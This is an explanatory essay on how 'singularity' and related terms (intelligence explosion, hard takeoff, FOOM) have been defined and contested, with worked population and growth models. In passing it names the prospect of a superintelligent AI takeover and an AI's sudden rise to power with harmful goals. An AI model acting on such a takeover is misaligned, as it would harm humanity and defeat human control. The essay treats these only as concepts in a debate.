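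This is the best case for a shared meaning. It covers both Good's machines and Vinge's enhanced humans, and it excludes faster phones. It also classifies some hard cases sensibly. The physicist Eric Chaisson expects acceleration and superintelligence but no discontinuity, because he thinks the step would matter no more on a cosmic scale than the earlier emergence of other complex systems. Eden counts him as a critic of singularity hypotheses, although Chaisson expects the event that Vinge called the essence of the Singularity.

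But this claim depends on the words "careful" and "by the middle of this century." Eden names Hanson among those who elaborated the term, yet farming and industry, the past singularities in Hanson's model, involved no superintelligence. They don't count as counterexamples because they are in the past. Eden also says the word can still mean either a takeover by artificial superintelligence, which he ranks among the greatest threats to humanity, or an enhancement of humans that would end most present miseries. Accounts with the same three features can therefore describe very different events.

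Kurzweil is the hardest case because he did more than anyone to popularize the word, yet his smooth curves mark no single event. When the writer Kevin Kelly objected that an exponential curve has no special point, Kurzweil agreed in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'* (2006) that an exponential "looks the same everywhere" and wrote that the singularity "is not a discrete event".

He argued that equal steps on the curve can have very unequal consequences. When the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, doubled three times from 10,000 nodes to 80,000, only a few thousand scientists cared. Ten years later, three doublings took the network from 10 million nodes to 80 million, and it changed the world.

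Kurzweil's account fits one half of Eden's definition of discontinuity well and the other badly. It fits the idea of a turning point spread over decades. But the internet also brought a turning point in that sense, so only superintelligence would then distinguish the singularity from other big changes. The account fits badly with the idea of a limit on foresight. Kurzweil, too, compares the singularity to an event horizon, but he says that seeing past it is "difficult", not impossible, and that we can use our intelligence to make meaningful statements about what lies beyond.

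Even whether growth accelerates depends on how it is measured. The philosopher David Thorstad adopted Eden's scheme, with the general intelligence of artificial agents as the quantity that grows. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), he points out that economists and others usually measure growth rates in relative terms, so that going from 1 to 2 and going from 2 to 4 count as equal growth. By that measure a plain exponential does not accelerate, because its percentage rate is constant. It accelerates only in absolute terms, where the step from 2 to 4 is twice the size of the step from 1 to 2.

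Exponential growth can also be slow. At 2% a year, a thousandfold increase takes almost 350 years, and with a doubling every two years it takes 20. In Bostrom's model of an intelligence explosion, intelligence grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18 months. Kurzweil's account meets the stricter standard only if, as he also claims, the rate of exponential growth is itself growing exponentially.

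### Four invented cases

People who disagree about a word often also disagree about the facts. Invented cases settle the facts in advance, so any remaining disagreement is about meaning.

- Stall: AI matches an average human at every mental task and then never improves.
- Steady progress: computing power per dollar doubles every year for thirty years, which makes it about a billion times greater. Nothing becomes more intelligent than the ablest humans, and forecasters get the main developments right.
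- Self-redesign: an AI system designs a more intelligent successor, which designs a better one, and within a year the newest version is as far beyond people as people are beyond mice.
- Unpredictable society: financial software, gene technology and new weapons arrive faster and faster, none of them more intelligent than their makers, until nobody can forecast next year's prices or politics.

| Case | Accelerating change | Event horizon (Vinge) | Prediction horizon (Sandberg's wording) | Intelligence explosion (Chalmers's core sense) | Eden's three features |
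|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stall | Depends on copying | No | Depends on copying | No | No |
| Steady progress | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Self-redesign | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Unpredictable society | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |

The stalled AI is harder to judge because its owners could copy it. In one of Hanson's models, machines that can replace human workers raise economic growth at least tenfold and the economy doubles in months, partly because factories can build machines to meet demand, whereas human workers take years to grow up. Sandberg concludes that extremely rapid growth is likely once anyone can copy mental capital cheaply. The stall might then bring accelerating change, and perhaps an unpredictable future, without any single machine surpassing us. The definition in *The New Yorker* required only that AI equal humankind, so the stall would already count as the Singularity.

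Steady progress counts only as accelerating change, and Thorstad's relative measure would exclude it even from that. In a weaker sense of the word, common in business, exponentially improving technologies disrupt one industry after another. Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* distinguishes this from Kurzweil's sense, in which all of human life changes at once. Steady progress would almost certainly fit the business sense, but whether it fit Kurzweil's would depend on what people did with the computers.

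Yudkowsky and Sandberg both credit the horizon sense to Vinge, but they word it differently. In Yudkowsky's version, technology has to improve on human intelligence. In Sandberg's, either "rapid change or the emergence of superhuman intelligence" can make the future impossible to predict. A society that rapid change alone has made unpredictable is therefore a singularity on Sandberg's wording but not on Yudkowsky's. Yudkowsky's version is closer to Vinge's own paper, which makes greater-than-human intelligence essential.

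Sandberg's version also has a low threshold. He notes that experts are already usually poor at long-term forecasting. He also describes Kay Hamacher's work on markets in which price and quantity keep adjusting to each other. In some of these models, a tiny uncertainty about the starting point grows exponentially, which limits prediction even without a new kind of mind.

Self-redesign counts as a singularity in every column, but it would contradict the strong claim about accelerating change, because a one-year leap to superintelligence would make any forecast based on the old curve wrong. It also does not meet Chalmers's very strict sense, because nothing in it is infinite.

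Vinge's, Chalmers's and Eden's definitions agree on all four cases, but only because I. J. Good's feedback loop and superhuman minds happen to go together in those cases. A linear singularity, in which machines pass us at a steady pace with no feedback loop, would meet Vinge's definition but not Chalmers's, which requires the loop, or Eden's, which requires acceleration.

### Was there one precise meaning to preserve?

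The word has never had a single precise meaning in general use. Ulam's phrase was vague. Vinge's 1993 paper is the best candidate for a founding text, and its condition of greater-than-human intelligence is fairly definite, but Vinge combined that condition with a limit on prediction and a feedback loop, neither of which it requires. Later specialists disagreed about which part mattered most. Yudkowsky says the original meaning is the event horizon, or limit on prediction, while Chalmers suggests the core meaning is the intelligence explosion, which Good had named without using the word "singularity".

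Individual authors have stipulated precise meanings for "singularity". Chalmers noted that people use the term in several ways, chose one, and said he would keep to it. Kendiukhov did the same with a different meaning. The DT Next commentary said the term "has a precise meaning", which is true within either paper but not of the word in general.

Every sense in the table covers an AI that redesigns itself to superintelligence within a year, and most of the careful accounts require superhuman intelligence in some form. The senses differ on cases that lack some of these features. Using "singularity" for change too fast to keep up with departs from Vinge, Chalmers and Eden, but that sense was in print by 1989, in Stiegler's story, four years before Vinge's paper.

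## Does adding "technological" remove the confusion?

Adding "technological" to "singularity" nearly always keeps people from thinking of a black hole when the speaker means artificial intelligence. But it does little to keep them from thinking of very fast change when the speaker means machines that redesign themselves.

### The field and the event

Two computer scientists have made the same remark, one without the adjective "technological" and one with it. Ed Felten of Princeton University made it in *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity* (Princeton CITP), a title that looks like a contradiction until the reader notices the capital letter. Toby Walsh (2016) wrote in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* that "the technological singularity is not a mathematical singularity", which does not look like a contradiction.

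Adding "technological" usually separates the AI sense of "singularity" from the others, but this solves the smaller problem, since context usually makes clear whether an article is about AI or black holes. The adjective also doesn't always separate the fields. In Kendiukhov's model, AI becomes infinitely advanced about twelve years after the start, and that point is both a technological and a mathematical singularity.

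Adding "technological" does little to clarify which event is meant, as Walsh's 2016 forecast shows. He expected machines with superhuman intelligence in 30 or 40 years but thought a technological singularity improbable. He used the term for a machine that redesigns itself until its intelligence grows exponentially and exceeds ours by orders of magnitude. Under Kendiukhov's weak definition, which only requires machine intelligence to exceed human intelligence, Walsh was forecasting a technological singularity by about 2056.

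Bostrom separated three things that authors had called "the singularity": a time when technology develops extremely fast ("verticality"), the creation of superhuman AI ("superintelligence"), and a time beyond which we can predict almost nothing ("unpredictability"). All three are technological, so readers cannot tell from the phrase "technological singularity" which one is meant.

Even a fixed definition of "technological singularity" can leave its date open. Wikipedia has defined the term as a hypothetical event in which technological growth accelerates beyond human control and changes civilization unpredictably. The blogger blakeelias replied that growth may already be beyond human control, since no person or society steers it, and asked whether the past seventy years should then count as "post-singularity". Technology still depends on people, though. If everyone vanished today, data centres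 would rust and driverless cars would run out of charge. The blogger therefore proposed a different milestone, the moment when technology starts to produce and maintain itself, which would give the phrase another possible meaning.

### Does the word claim too much?

A stronger objection is that the event would not be a singularity of any kind, so adding "technological" does not help. The novelist Ramez Naam argued this in a 2014 debate with the futurist George Dvorsky, *Is It Time to Give Up on the Singularity?* Naam believed that people could in principle build machines more intelligent than themselves. But he argued that a machine twice as smart as a human could not thereby make itself infinitely smart, and that if nothing goes to infinity, "we should stop using the word", which for him "means a divide by zero".

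Mathematicians also use "singularity" for points where every value is finite, such as the corner in the graph of the absolute value of x. Suppose a quantity doubles every two years until 2040 and every month afterwards. Its value in 2040 is finite, but its slope jumps, so the curve has a singularity there. An abrupt enough take-off could therefore be called a singularity in the mathematical sense without anything becoming infinite. Dvorsky had something like this in mind when he answered that nobody claimed AI would go from zero to infinity, only to a very high value in a short time. No real process changes its growth rate in an instant, though, so the corner would also be a feature of the model rather than of the process.

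A smooth exponential doesn't even have a corner. In complex analysis it does have an essential singularity, the kind Ulam named, but only at the point at infinity, which is not a date. In *The Singularity is Nonsense*, Tim Tyler objected, as Kelly also did to Kurzweil, that an exponential curve has no special point to name. He expected nobody would ever look back and date the technological singularity to a particular day. He also disliked the suggestion that it could happen only once, and called the whole usage "an appalling mistake".

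Felten pointed out that a literal singularity requires doubling times that shrink towards zero, and that even growth faster than exponential ordinarily doesn't produce one. The doubling times have to shrink fast enough, as they do when each is half the one before. Doubling times of 1 year, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on also shrink towards zero, but their sum grows without limit. The quantity would double ten thousand times in under ten years and still be finite at every date.

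Felten went further and wrote that virtually nothing in nature or human affairs grows faster than exponentially over time. The AI researcher Paul Christiano disputed this in a comment under the post, noting that annual population growth had risen from 0.001% to 0.01%, then 0.1%, then 1%. This shortened the doubling time from roughly 69,000 years to 70. Christiano accepted that growth rates cannot rise forever, but thought that most people would call it a singularity if they rose much further. He was right about the history, but he was no longer using "singularity" in the literal sense that Felten was testing, because steady growth of 100% a year is still exponential.

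Walsh noted that many proponents argue only for exponential growth, which becomes a straight line if we measure intelligence on a logarithmic scale. Hyperbolic growth can be straightened in a similar way. If x = 1/(1 − t), then 1 − 1/x = t, so the quantity measured as 1 − 1/x rises in a straight line and reaches 1 at t = 1. This rescaling matters little for population, where the natural scale is a count of people. But intelligence has no agreed unit, so whether its growth has a finite-time singularity depends partly on which unit the modeller picks.

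Walsh called these points "quibbles" and went on using the term. Treating them as minor seems right if an author uses the word only to name a hypothesis and then defines that hypothesis. The points matter more when readers infer the hypothesis from the word, as Naam and Tyler feared. Naam complained that people already invoked the Singularity as the coming answer to illness, poverty and climate change.

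### Is the metaphor a horizon?

Dvorsky's main reply was that the word never referred to a growth curve. He understood it as a term from cosmology meaning an event horizon. In his view, the technological version is a "social event horizon", a blind spot that exists because we cannot grasp what greater-than-human machine intelligence would do. He thought the word would be acceptable if speakers kept to that definition.

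Eden supports this reply with a history of the term, which he traces to gravitational singularities rather than mathematical ones. He likes the metaphor because quantities such as density become infinite, "or rather meaningless", at the centre of a black hole, much as IQ scores would stop meaning anything for a superintelligence. However, the canonical definition he quotes is Ulam's sentence, whose phrase comes from complex analysis and is older than the name "black hole". Eden's account fits Vinge's 1983 column, which compares the event to the centre of a black hole, but it is almost certainly wrong about Ulam's sentence.

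The origin matters less than whether the metaphor works. Tyler noticed that its defenders could not decide whether they meant a horizon, which nobody can see beyond, or a singularity, where things break down. He also denied that prediction fails at any particular date. Seeing far ahead has always been hard and always will be, because small uncertainties grow with time. Some things are unpredictable a few seconds ahead, while others are predictable for billions of years.

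Tyler's argument is a good objection to a horizon that moves forward with the forecaster. Suppose a forecaster in 1990 can see no further than 2020, and one in 2010 can see no further than 2040. Tyler's argument explains this moving limit without any special event. But if both forecasters can see no further than 2030, the limit is fixed to a date, and people get closer to it as time passes, as Vinge's science-fiction writers felt they were doing. Tyler's argument doesn't refute Vinge's claim that there is a fixed limit, because Vinge gave a separate reason for it, the arrival of minds greater than ours. Whether that limit exists is therefore a question about those minds.

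A failed model is not enough to make a singularity either. Vinge called the event a point where our models must be discarded. As blakeelias observes, a singularity in a model is one reason to stop using it at that point, but scientists also discard models when they find a more accurate one or a simpler explanation. If the definition required only a failed model, a singularity would occur every few years.

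Dvorsky changed his position later in the same exchange. He agreed with Naam that the word had too many definitions and too much baggage, and said it was time to retire it, partly because it "describes what we don't know rather than what we do know". He suggested "Machine Intelligence Explosion" and "Superintelligent Digital Ecologies". Both describe what the machines would do and omit the limit on prediction that he had just been defending. Tyler also preferred another term, Good's "intelligence explosion".

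### The singularity of 13 November 2026

Felten doubts that anything in the human world grows towards a literal singularity. A famous test case is *Doomsday* (1960), in which von Foerster, Mora and Amiot published a formula for the world's population that becomes infinite in November 2026. They called the infinite point an "interesting singularity", in the mathematical sense, two years after Ulam's sentence and 23 years before Vinge's column.

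They began with the usual assumption that crowding slows growth, and argued that people might be an exception. Animals that cannot communicate compete with one another. People form coalitions and can play, in effect, as one team against nature, so a larger population might raise living standards and grow faster. To express this, the three let the growth rate rise with the size of the population N. They fitted the result to 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958 and obtained

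N = 179,000,000,000 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where t is the year. The exponent is so close to 1 that the formula amounts to dividing 179 billion by the number of years left, and the population doubles each time the years left fall by half. With 66 years to go, in late 1960, the formula gives 2.8 billion people. With 33 to go it gives 5.6 billion, and with 16 and a half to go, 11.2 billion. The typical error over the whole record was about 7%.

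The paper mistakenly gives the doubling time as 0.445 times the years left. Its formula gives about 0.503, which makes the doubling time for 1960 34 years instead of 30. The mistake doesn't affect the date.

The fit put doomsday at 2026.87, plus or minus 5.5 years, so anything from mid-2021 to mid-2032 was consistent with it. Even without that error, two decimal places of a year can't identify a single day, because they span almost four days. In *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026), the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen explained that Friday the 13th was von Foerster's birthday and that choosing it was a joke.

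| Date | Population by the formula | Actual population |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 1960 | 2.8 billion | about 3 billion |
| Start of 1994 | 5.6 billion | ahead of the formula |
| 2024 | 63 billion at the start of the year | about 8.2 billion |
| 13 October 2026 | about 2 trillion | about 8.3 billion |

IBTimes UK's *End of the World Today?* (2026) reports the United Nations estimate of the 2024 population, and DeGeurin's *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026) gives the October 2026 figure. According to the formula, the world's population should have passed 8.3 billion in 2004.

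The formula did well for more than thirty years. Umpleby's 1987 paper in *Science* was titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule", and Willms's *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* found the population still ahead in 1994, halfway to the date. The historian Alan MacEachern puts the start of the failure around 1993, which roughly agrees with Willms.

But the good fit was misleading for most of that time. World population growth peaked at about 2.3% a year in 1963, according to IBTimes UK. The formula gives about 1.6% for that year, which is why the real population ran ahead. After that the real growth rate fell, whereas the formula reaches infinity because its growth rate keeps rising. This reversal began three years after the formula was published, but it took another thirty years to show in the population total, which still fit the formula well in 1990.

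Demographers objected at once that a population's doubling time cannot fall below the nine months a baby takes to develop, as The Week's *Why scientists in 1960s predicted world would end on Friday* (2026) recounts. The formula's doubling time fell below nine months in May 2025, about a year and a half before the date when it predicts an infinite population, so it could not have held until then whatever people chose to do. The formula also fails for the distant past. Von Foerster and his co-authors used it to calculate when the population was one and got 200 billion years ago, long before the universe began.

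Cohen told Gibbs that von Foerster had not allowed for people choosing to have fewer children. That is true of the formula but a little unfair to the paper, whose last page discusses holding the population steady by cutting the average family to just over two children. The title also included a condition that readers tended to overlook, that the population keep growing as it had for two millennia. Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* introduced von Foerster as the latest person "to cry extinction of the human race". In 1963 a witness from the chemical industry told a Canadian parliamentary committee that the paper was an argument for pesticides. When the day came, UA.News' *November 13 marked the date of humanity's collapse predicted by von Foerster* (2026) said he had assumed exponential growth, which would not have produced a date.

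Kendiukhov defends models of progress that reach infinity by quoting Johansen and Sornette, who hold that singularities are "not present in reality but foreshadow an important transition or change of regime". Population growth did change regime, but it did so in the 1960s, some sixty years early, and the change was a slowdown. The infinity meant that the growth rule had to fail before November 2026, but it did not show when the rule would fail or what would replace it.

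The growth rule might hold long enough for something dramatic to happen before it fails. In Kendiukhov's own model, AI reaches the human level in year ten and infinity 2.2 years later. If the rule failed a year before the infinite date, AI would be at about twice the human level. If it failed a month before, AI would be at about 26 times that level. Either would be an event worth naming, but the model doesn't predict when the rule will fail, which could be before AI reaches the human level.

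This weakens Naam's demand for a literal infinity. If people used "singularity" only when something becomes infinite, the word would apply to points in formulas and not to actual events. The best-known literal singularity with a date in human history fell on an ordinary Friday. His worry about what the word suggests still holds, because many people saw a formula with an infinity in it and expected a catastrophe.

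### "AI", "economic", "legal" and "gentle"

Writers have put other adjectives in front of "singularity", and some of these narrow its meaning. "AI singularity", now common in headlines, excludes three of Vinge's four routes to superhuman intelligence, including the biological one. This prevents the confusion Eden found in the press between machines that surpass us and technology that enhances us. The term still leaves open whether the machines must merely match people, surpass them or redesign themselves. Kendiukhov's "strong singularity" narrows the word much further, to a single line of mathematics, but it names something that cannot occur.

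Other adjectives carry the word into new subjects. The economist William Nordhaus asked in 2015 whether we were approaching an "economic singularity". Kendiukhov notes that he meant a significant acceleration of growth. Nordhaus did not distinguish growth that reaches infinity at a finite date from growth that never does. The law professor Benjamin Alarie wrote in 2016 of a "legal singularity", a future point beyond which AI has helped to specify the law so completely that little legal uncertainty remains. Alarie's singularity would make the law predictable, whereas Dvorsky's is the point at which prediction fails. The two uses share only the idea of a threshold that computers help us to cross.

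Tyler had mocked this pattern in advance. He compared people who assign the technological singularity to a particular year, on the grounds that unprecedented inventions will appear in it, to someone who claims that the 1960s contained "the sociological singularity", and he found both claims silly.

Sam Altman put "gentle" before "singularity" in the title of a 2025 essay. Rather than naming a field or adding a condition, the adjective removes the abruptness that Eden, for one, thought common to careful accounts. Eden did allow a turning point to last for decades, however. A gentle singularity is possible on Kurzweil's account, whose curves have no break, but the phrase contradicts itself on an account that requires a sudden rupture.

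Adding adjectives to "singularity" has probably spread the word more than it has narrowed it. With each new adjective, writers treat "singularity" as a general noun for a threshold in any subject, which is the use that people who would reserve the word for one event are trying to prevent. The adjectives that narrow the meaning could offset this only if writers kept them, but writers usually drop them.

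Vinge mostly dropped "technological" after the title of his 1993 paper. Felten never uses the word in his post. Walsh keeps it throughout his argument but drops it from his title and two of his headings. Dropping it doesn't confuse people who read the whole article, because they have seen the definition. It is more of a problem in a title, which many people see without reading further. Kendiukhov's full title includes both "finite-time" and "technological", but his running title is "A Finite-Time Singularity Model". A reader who sees only the running title cannot tell whether the model concerns technology, a population or a collapsing star.

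## Why did many AI risk researchers drop the word?

Between 2008 and 2012, two organisations in the San Francisco Bay Area had "Singularity" in their names, and outsiders often confused them. Yudkowsky and his partners founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000. It later studied how to keep machines smarter than people from doing catastrophic harm. Singularity University, with Kurzweil as its driving force, began in 2008 and encouraged people to develop new technologies for humanity's benefit.

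Joshua Fox (2013), in *The Singularity Wars*, wrote that the Singularity Institute and Singularity University had almost nothing in common except the word. Yudkowsky favoured the intelligence explosion and Kurzweil favoured accelerating change, two of the three schools in Yudkowsky's essay. Fox thought the university barely fitted even Kurzweil's definition, because Kurzweil wrote about a change in the human condition around the 2040s, while the university mostly dealt with technology that was just arriving. Yudkowsky called this "technoyay". A reader replied that the university would certainly object, since helping people ride accelerating change is a reasonable way to work on a singularity that consists of accelerating change. Fox answered that Kurzweil talks a lot about a point where change becomes blindingly fast, while the university concentrated on the slow stage before it.

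The two organisations did have people in common. Kurzweil helped the institute launch its annual conference, the Singularity Summit, in 2006, and the institute listed him as a board member for some years up to 2010. According to a commenter who had looked at the board minutes, Kurzweil didn't know he was on the board for most of that time because of a misunderstanding. The Summit's speakers talked about whatever advanced technology interested them, so the institute's best-known event was closer to the university's subject than to the institute's own.

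The university bought the Summit in December 2012. The next month the institute renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI.

### Brand confusion or a worn-out word?

MIRI said it agreed to change its name when it sold the Summit to Singularity University, to avoid "brand confusion" with the university. Fox wrote that the university had bought the entire "Singularity" brand. In both accounts the new name was part of a sale, so the renaming is weak evidence that the institute's staff thought badly of the word.

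The institute's market research is also fairly weak evidence. Researchers said they might feel awkward working for an organisation whose name sounded too narrow or "partisan". They also warned that an organisation's work can change, so its name should be very general. An "Intelligence Explosion Institute" would also have been too specific. MIRI pointed to names such as the Santa Fe Institute, which doesn't describe the institute's work.

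The confusion seems to have been real, though the evidence is anecdotal and comes from people who welcomed the change. One reported that almost everyone who wasn't deeply familiar with both organisations mixed them up, including nearly every journalist. Another said that people in the pub who had heard of the singularity answered "ah, Kurzweil!"

Fox wrote that if "singularity" now meant "technoyay", it was time to stop using the word. He had heard graduates of Singularity University say "I was at Singularity last week", as other people might say they had been at Harvard.

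Renaming one organisation would solve brand confusion and let everyone else keep using the word, but other writers also had a reason to drop the word if it was no longer useful. Fox, who had wanted to replace the word, did not believe for long that it was no longer useful. In the discussion under his post, he wrote that there was no sense arguing about words, that the term could now mean accelerating technological change in general, and that it had become correct to describe the university's work as Singularity work.

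The institute also lost Michael Anissimov, who had handled much of its public communication and had insisted that "singularity" refers to greater-than-human intelligence, not to flying cars. In MIRI's *March Newsletter* of 2013, Luke Muehlhauser, the executive director, wrote that Anissimov had left in January because of the Summit's sale and major changes to the institute's communications strategy.

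### Writers who set the word aside

Some researchers had already distanced themselves from the word in print. In 2012 Muehlhauser and his colleague Anna Salamon published *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import*, a survey of the arguments about superhuman AI. They noted that people associated "singularity" with several claims that the two of them did not want to defend, so they began by listing what they were not claiming. They would not tell detailed stories about the future, because a story with many steps is improbable even if each step is likely. (If ten independent steps each have an 80% chance, the chance that all of them happen is about 11%.) They did not assume that Moore's law would continue, that technological trends would be exponential, or even that AI progress would speed up.

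Most of those disclaimers concern accelerating change. Someone who heard "singularity" might assume the argument relied on Kurzweil's curves, doubt the curves, and stop reading. Muehlhauser and Salamon thought AI might surpass people whether or not the curves held, so using the word made it easy for critics to attack a claim that had little to do with their argument.

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, made the same distinction. He wrote that the intelligence explosion is a different thesis from a general economic or technological speedup, which is "now often termed a 'Singularity.'" His example of a speedup was Hanson's model of an economy that doubles within months. The model contains no mind more intelligent than an existing human, so it cannot show whether such a mind would invent another. The phrase "now often" also suggests that he thought speedup had become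 the main meaning in general use.

The best-known rejection came a year later. On the first page of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) says the book is not about "technological acceleration", "exponential growth" or the miscellaneous notions that people gather under the name "the singularity". Two pages later he explains that people had used the word confusedly in many different senses, and that it had acquired an "unholy (yet almost millenarian) aura of techno-utopian connotations". Most of these senses and connotations had no bearing on his argument, so he thought he would be clearer without the word. He kept one of the ideas associated with it, the intelligence explosion, and above all the prospect of machine superintelligence.

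Bostrom saw some value in the growth curves. He reports Hanson's estimates and works out that a third shift in growth, as large as the shifts to farming and industry, would have the world economy doubling about every two weeks. He adds that such growth is hard to imagine without minds much faster than ours. But he says the case for taking machine intelligence seriously does not depend on fitting curves to the past. His argument would therefore be no weaker if Hanson's estimates were wrong, and a title with "singularity" in it would have made that hard to see.

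His complaint about meanings is stronger than his complaint about connotations, because bad connotations can fade. After AI research disappointed its backers in the late 1980s, Bostrom recalls, "AI" became an unwanted epithet even among academics. Fox worked for a software company where nobody used the phrase "artificial intelligence" even in private, though one of its co-founders had a master's degree in AI. He was pleased that the name MIRI got rid of two taboo words. "AI" has since recovered, and companies now use it to market many of their products. A researcher who gave up the term in 2013 because of its reputation would have been avoiding a problem that was about to disappear.

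By the 2020s the habit had spread beyond these few writers. AISafety.info, a website that explains the field to newcomers, describes "singularity" as an inconsistently used term that alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, no longer use much. This is an insider's impression, since nobody seems to have counted how often they use the word. It also covers only one community, and the philosopher Thorstad, a critic of these ideas, was still writing about "the singularity hypothesis" in 2024.

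### Ladish, Bensinger and Soares

Jeffrey Ladish, an AI security researcher, noticed the same decline and asked about it on Twitter. He had seen the word less often among people who discuss humanity's future and didn't understand why, since many of them still thought an intelligence explosion was likely, even if a slow one. The exchange dates from the early 2020s. (A comment that Rob Bensinger added to it cites an essay that Yudkowsky published in December 2021.)

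Bensinger, who worked on communications at MIRI, answered that the word was vague and had become too closely tied to "Kurzweilian magical thinking". MIRI had therefore switched to a set of terms roughly like these, each of which adds a condition to the one before:

- rapid capability gain, where AI goes from having little impact to having an astronomically large one, quickly in absolute terms;
- hard takeoff, which is rapid capability gain with a discontinuity;
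- intelligence explosion, which is a hard takeoff that happens through recursive self-improvement, the process in which AI systems improve AI systems.

This is a third account of why the institute moved away from the word, and it explains the institute's vocabulary better than the 2013 announcement, which only explained the change of name. The two explanations are compatible, because an organisation can sell a brand for commercial reasons and separately conclude that the word is not useful in its papers.

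Bensinger's phrase "magical thinking" was a criticism of Kurzweil's reasoning. He objected that Kurzweil drew conclusions from surface trends such as economic growth, claimed to date inventions without any model of what would cause them, and rejected Yudkowsky's theses about advanced AI, including the claim that human values are complex and easy to get fatally wrong. One reader had taken the phrase as a complaint about optimism, but Bensinger said he expected an even sharper transition than Kurzweil did. Bostrom, by contrast, had complained about the word's associations. Bensinger's objections are reasons to disagree with Kurzweil, but not obviously reasons to stop using the word he made famous.

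Ladish accepted the distinctions but said that "intelligence explosion" sounds like a process, and he wanted a word for the outcome. Nate Soares, who ran MIRI at the time, replied that he still used "singularity" for the event and "post-singularity" for the time after it. He traced the word to Vinge's point that we can't foresee what happens after superintelligence arrives.

Ladish's problem is partly grammatical, and "after the explosion" solves that part. But the process and the outcome can also happen without each other. According to AISafety.info, Yudkowsky now thinks ordinary improvement of AI by humans might produce large leaps in capability before recursive self-improvement does. Superintelligence would then arrive without an intelligence explosion in Good's sense, and anyone who had replaced "singularity" with "intelligence explosion" would have to say that none had happened. Recursive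 self-improvement could also start and then stall short of superintelligence. "The arrival of superintelligence" names Ladish's outcome exactly, but it is three words longer than "singularity" and provides no adjective for the years that follow.

### The substitutes

The Australian writer Damien Broderick tried a different word before MIRI did, calling his 1997 book on the subject *The Spike*. "Spike" has no mystical associations and brings to mind a line on a graph that shoots up. But when Bostrom plots world output over 10,000 years on a linear scale, the line already looks like a right angle, and a closer view shows that it rose visibly above zero only in about the last century. A reader could therefore say that the spike has already happened. The word also wrongly suggests a later fall, because most things that spike, such as prices and fevers, come down again.

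"Intelligence explosion" has done much better, perhaps because it names a cause. Yudkowsky's comparison with a nuclear chain reaction also let him name the alternatives. In a chain reaction, each neutron leads to some average number of new neutrons, and he applies the same measure to an AI's improvements. If each improvement leads to fewer than one more on average, he calls the result an "intelligence fizzle". If the average is barely above one, he calls it an "intelligence combustion", a gradual rise in economic growth that leaves people some time to react. An explosion requires an average well above one.

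The first human-made nuclear pile to sustain a chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942, had a k of 1.0006, meaning that each fission caused an average of 1.0006 more. Its neutron level doubled every two minutes, fourteen times in 28 minutes. The growth was this slow because k exceeded one only with the help of neutrons that emerge after a delay. Had k been 1.0006 without them, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second, and fourteen doublings would have taken less than two seconds. Yudkowsky says he is not arguing by analogy, since uranium is not intelligent and a pile doesn't try to push its control rods back out. He uses the vocabulary of chain reactions because it can describe the same loop dying out, continuing slowly or running away, while "singularity" has no term for failure.

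"Explosion" also has the drawback of sounding destructive. Yudkowsky felt obliged to add a footnote saying that an AI's sudden rise to great power could be good or bad, depending on the AI's goals.

The term has also stretched. Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, examines a recent model by Davidson and colleagues in which A stands for the efficiency of AI software, that is, for how much work it gets out of each unit of computing. The amount of AI labour is then C × A, where C is the available computing power. The model takes over an economist's equation for how research makes progress, in which the growth of A is proportional to

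L^λ × A^(1−β)

where L is the amount of research labour, λ is at most 1 and allows for researchers duplicating one another's work, and β allows for good ideas getting harder to find.

Suppose λ is 0.8 and β is 0.5. With a fixed staff of human researchers, A grows at a rate proportional to A^0.5, which is slower than exponential. If AI does the research, L rises with A, and A grows at a rate proportional to A^1.3, which is faster than exponential and produces a finite-time singularity. If β is 1 instead, the exponent is only 0.8, so there is no singularity even when AI does all the research.

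No system in this model becomes more intelligent. The number of workers grows while their ability stays the same, as might happen if somebody copied the invented AI that stalled at the level of an average human. Ord points out that this is an efficiency explosion, or more exactly a labour explosion. He still finds the model useful as a lower bound, since the AIs could also work on raising their intelligence. But researchers who call it a model of an intelligence explosion are using the term for something that Good's definition leaves out, much as others had done with "singularity".

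### Takeoff and FOOM

"Takeoff" means the transition from modest AI to superintelligence, and people add adjectives to say how they expect it to happen. A hard takeoff is quick and sudden, and a soft one is gradual. Others distinguish fast from slow takeoffs, or discontinuous from continuous ones. The adjectives make disagreements easier to state, but they are not interchangeable. For example, an ability that doubles every day for a month without any jumps grows about a billionfold, so its growth is both fast and continuous.

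The word "slow" misleads people in the same way. AISafety.info notes that Paul Christiano's "slow takeoff" ends in hyperbolic growth, and a newcomer would hardly guess that the term could describe a curve with a mathematical singularity in it.

The obvious starting point for measuring a takeoff is "human-level AI", but that term is no clearer than the words it is supposed to replace. AI Impacts' *Glossary of AI Risk Terminology and common AI terms* warns that people use it ambiguously, and Yudkowsky avoided it for this reason when he explained "rapid capability gain". For example, AlphaZero plays chess and Go far better than any person but can do little else, so it is neither plainly subhuman nor plainly superhuman. Yudkowsky instead measured from AI that can do fairly neat things without changing the world much to AI that could destroy the world.

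The slang version is "FOOM", which AISafety.info suggests imitates the sound of a substance instantly expanding to a huge volume. Yudkowsky used "AI-go-FOOM" in 2013 as a colloquial name for his explosion scenario, and people use the word mostly in connection with his debate with Hanson. Both expected very fast change in the end, but Yudkowsky argued for a sudden leap by a single self-improving system, and Hanson for a more gradual process spread over many. FOOM is a vivid name for Yudkowsky's side of that debate and hard to confuse with anything else, but outside the debate even specialists define it differently.

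| Term | Whose definition | Must AI improve AI? | Must the change be sudden? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence explosion | Good | Yes | No such condition |
| Intelligence explosion | Bensinger | Yes | Yes |
| Hard takeoff | Bensinger and AISafety.info | No | Yes |
| FOOM | Bensinger | Yes | Yes |
| FOOM | AISafety.info | No | Yes |

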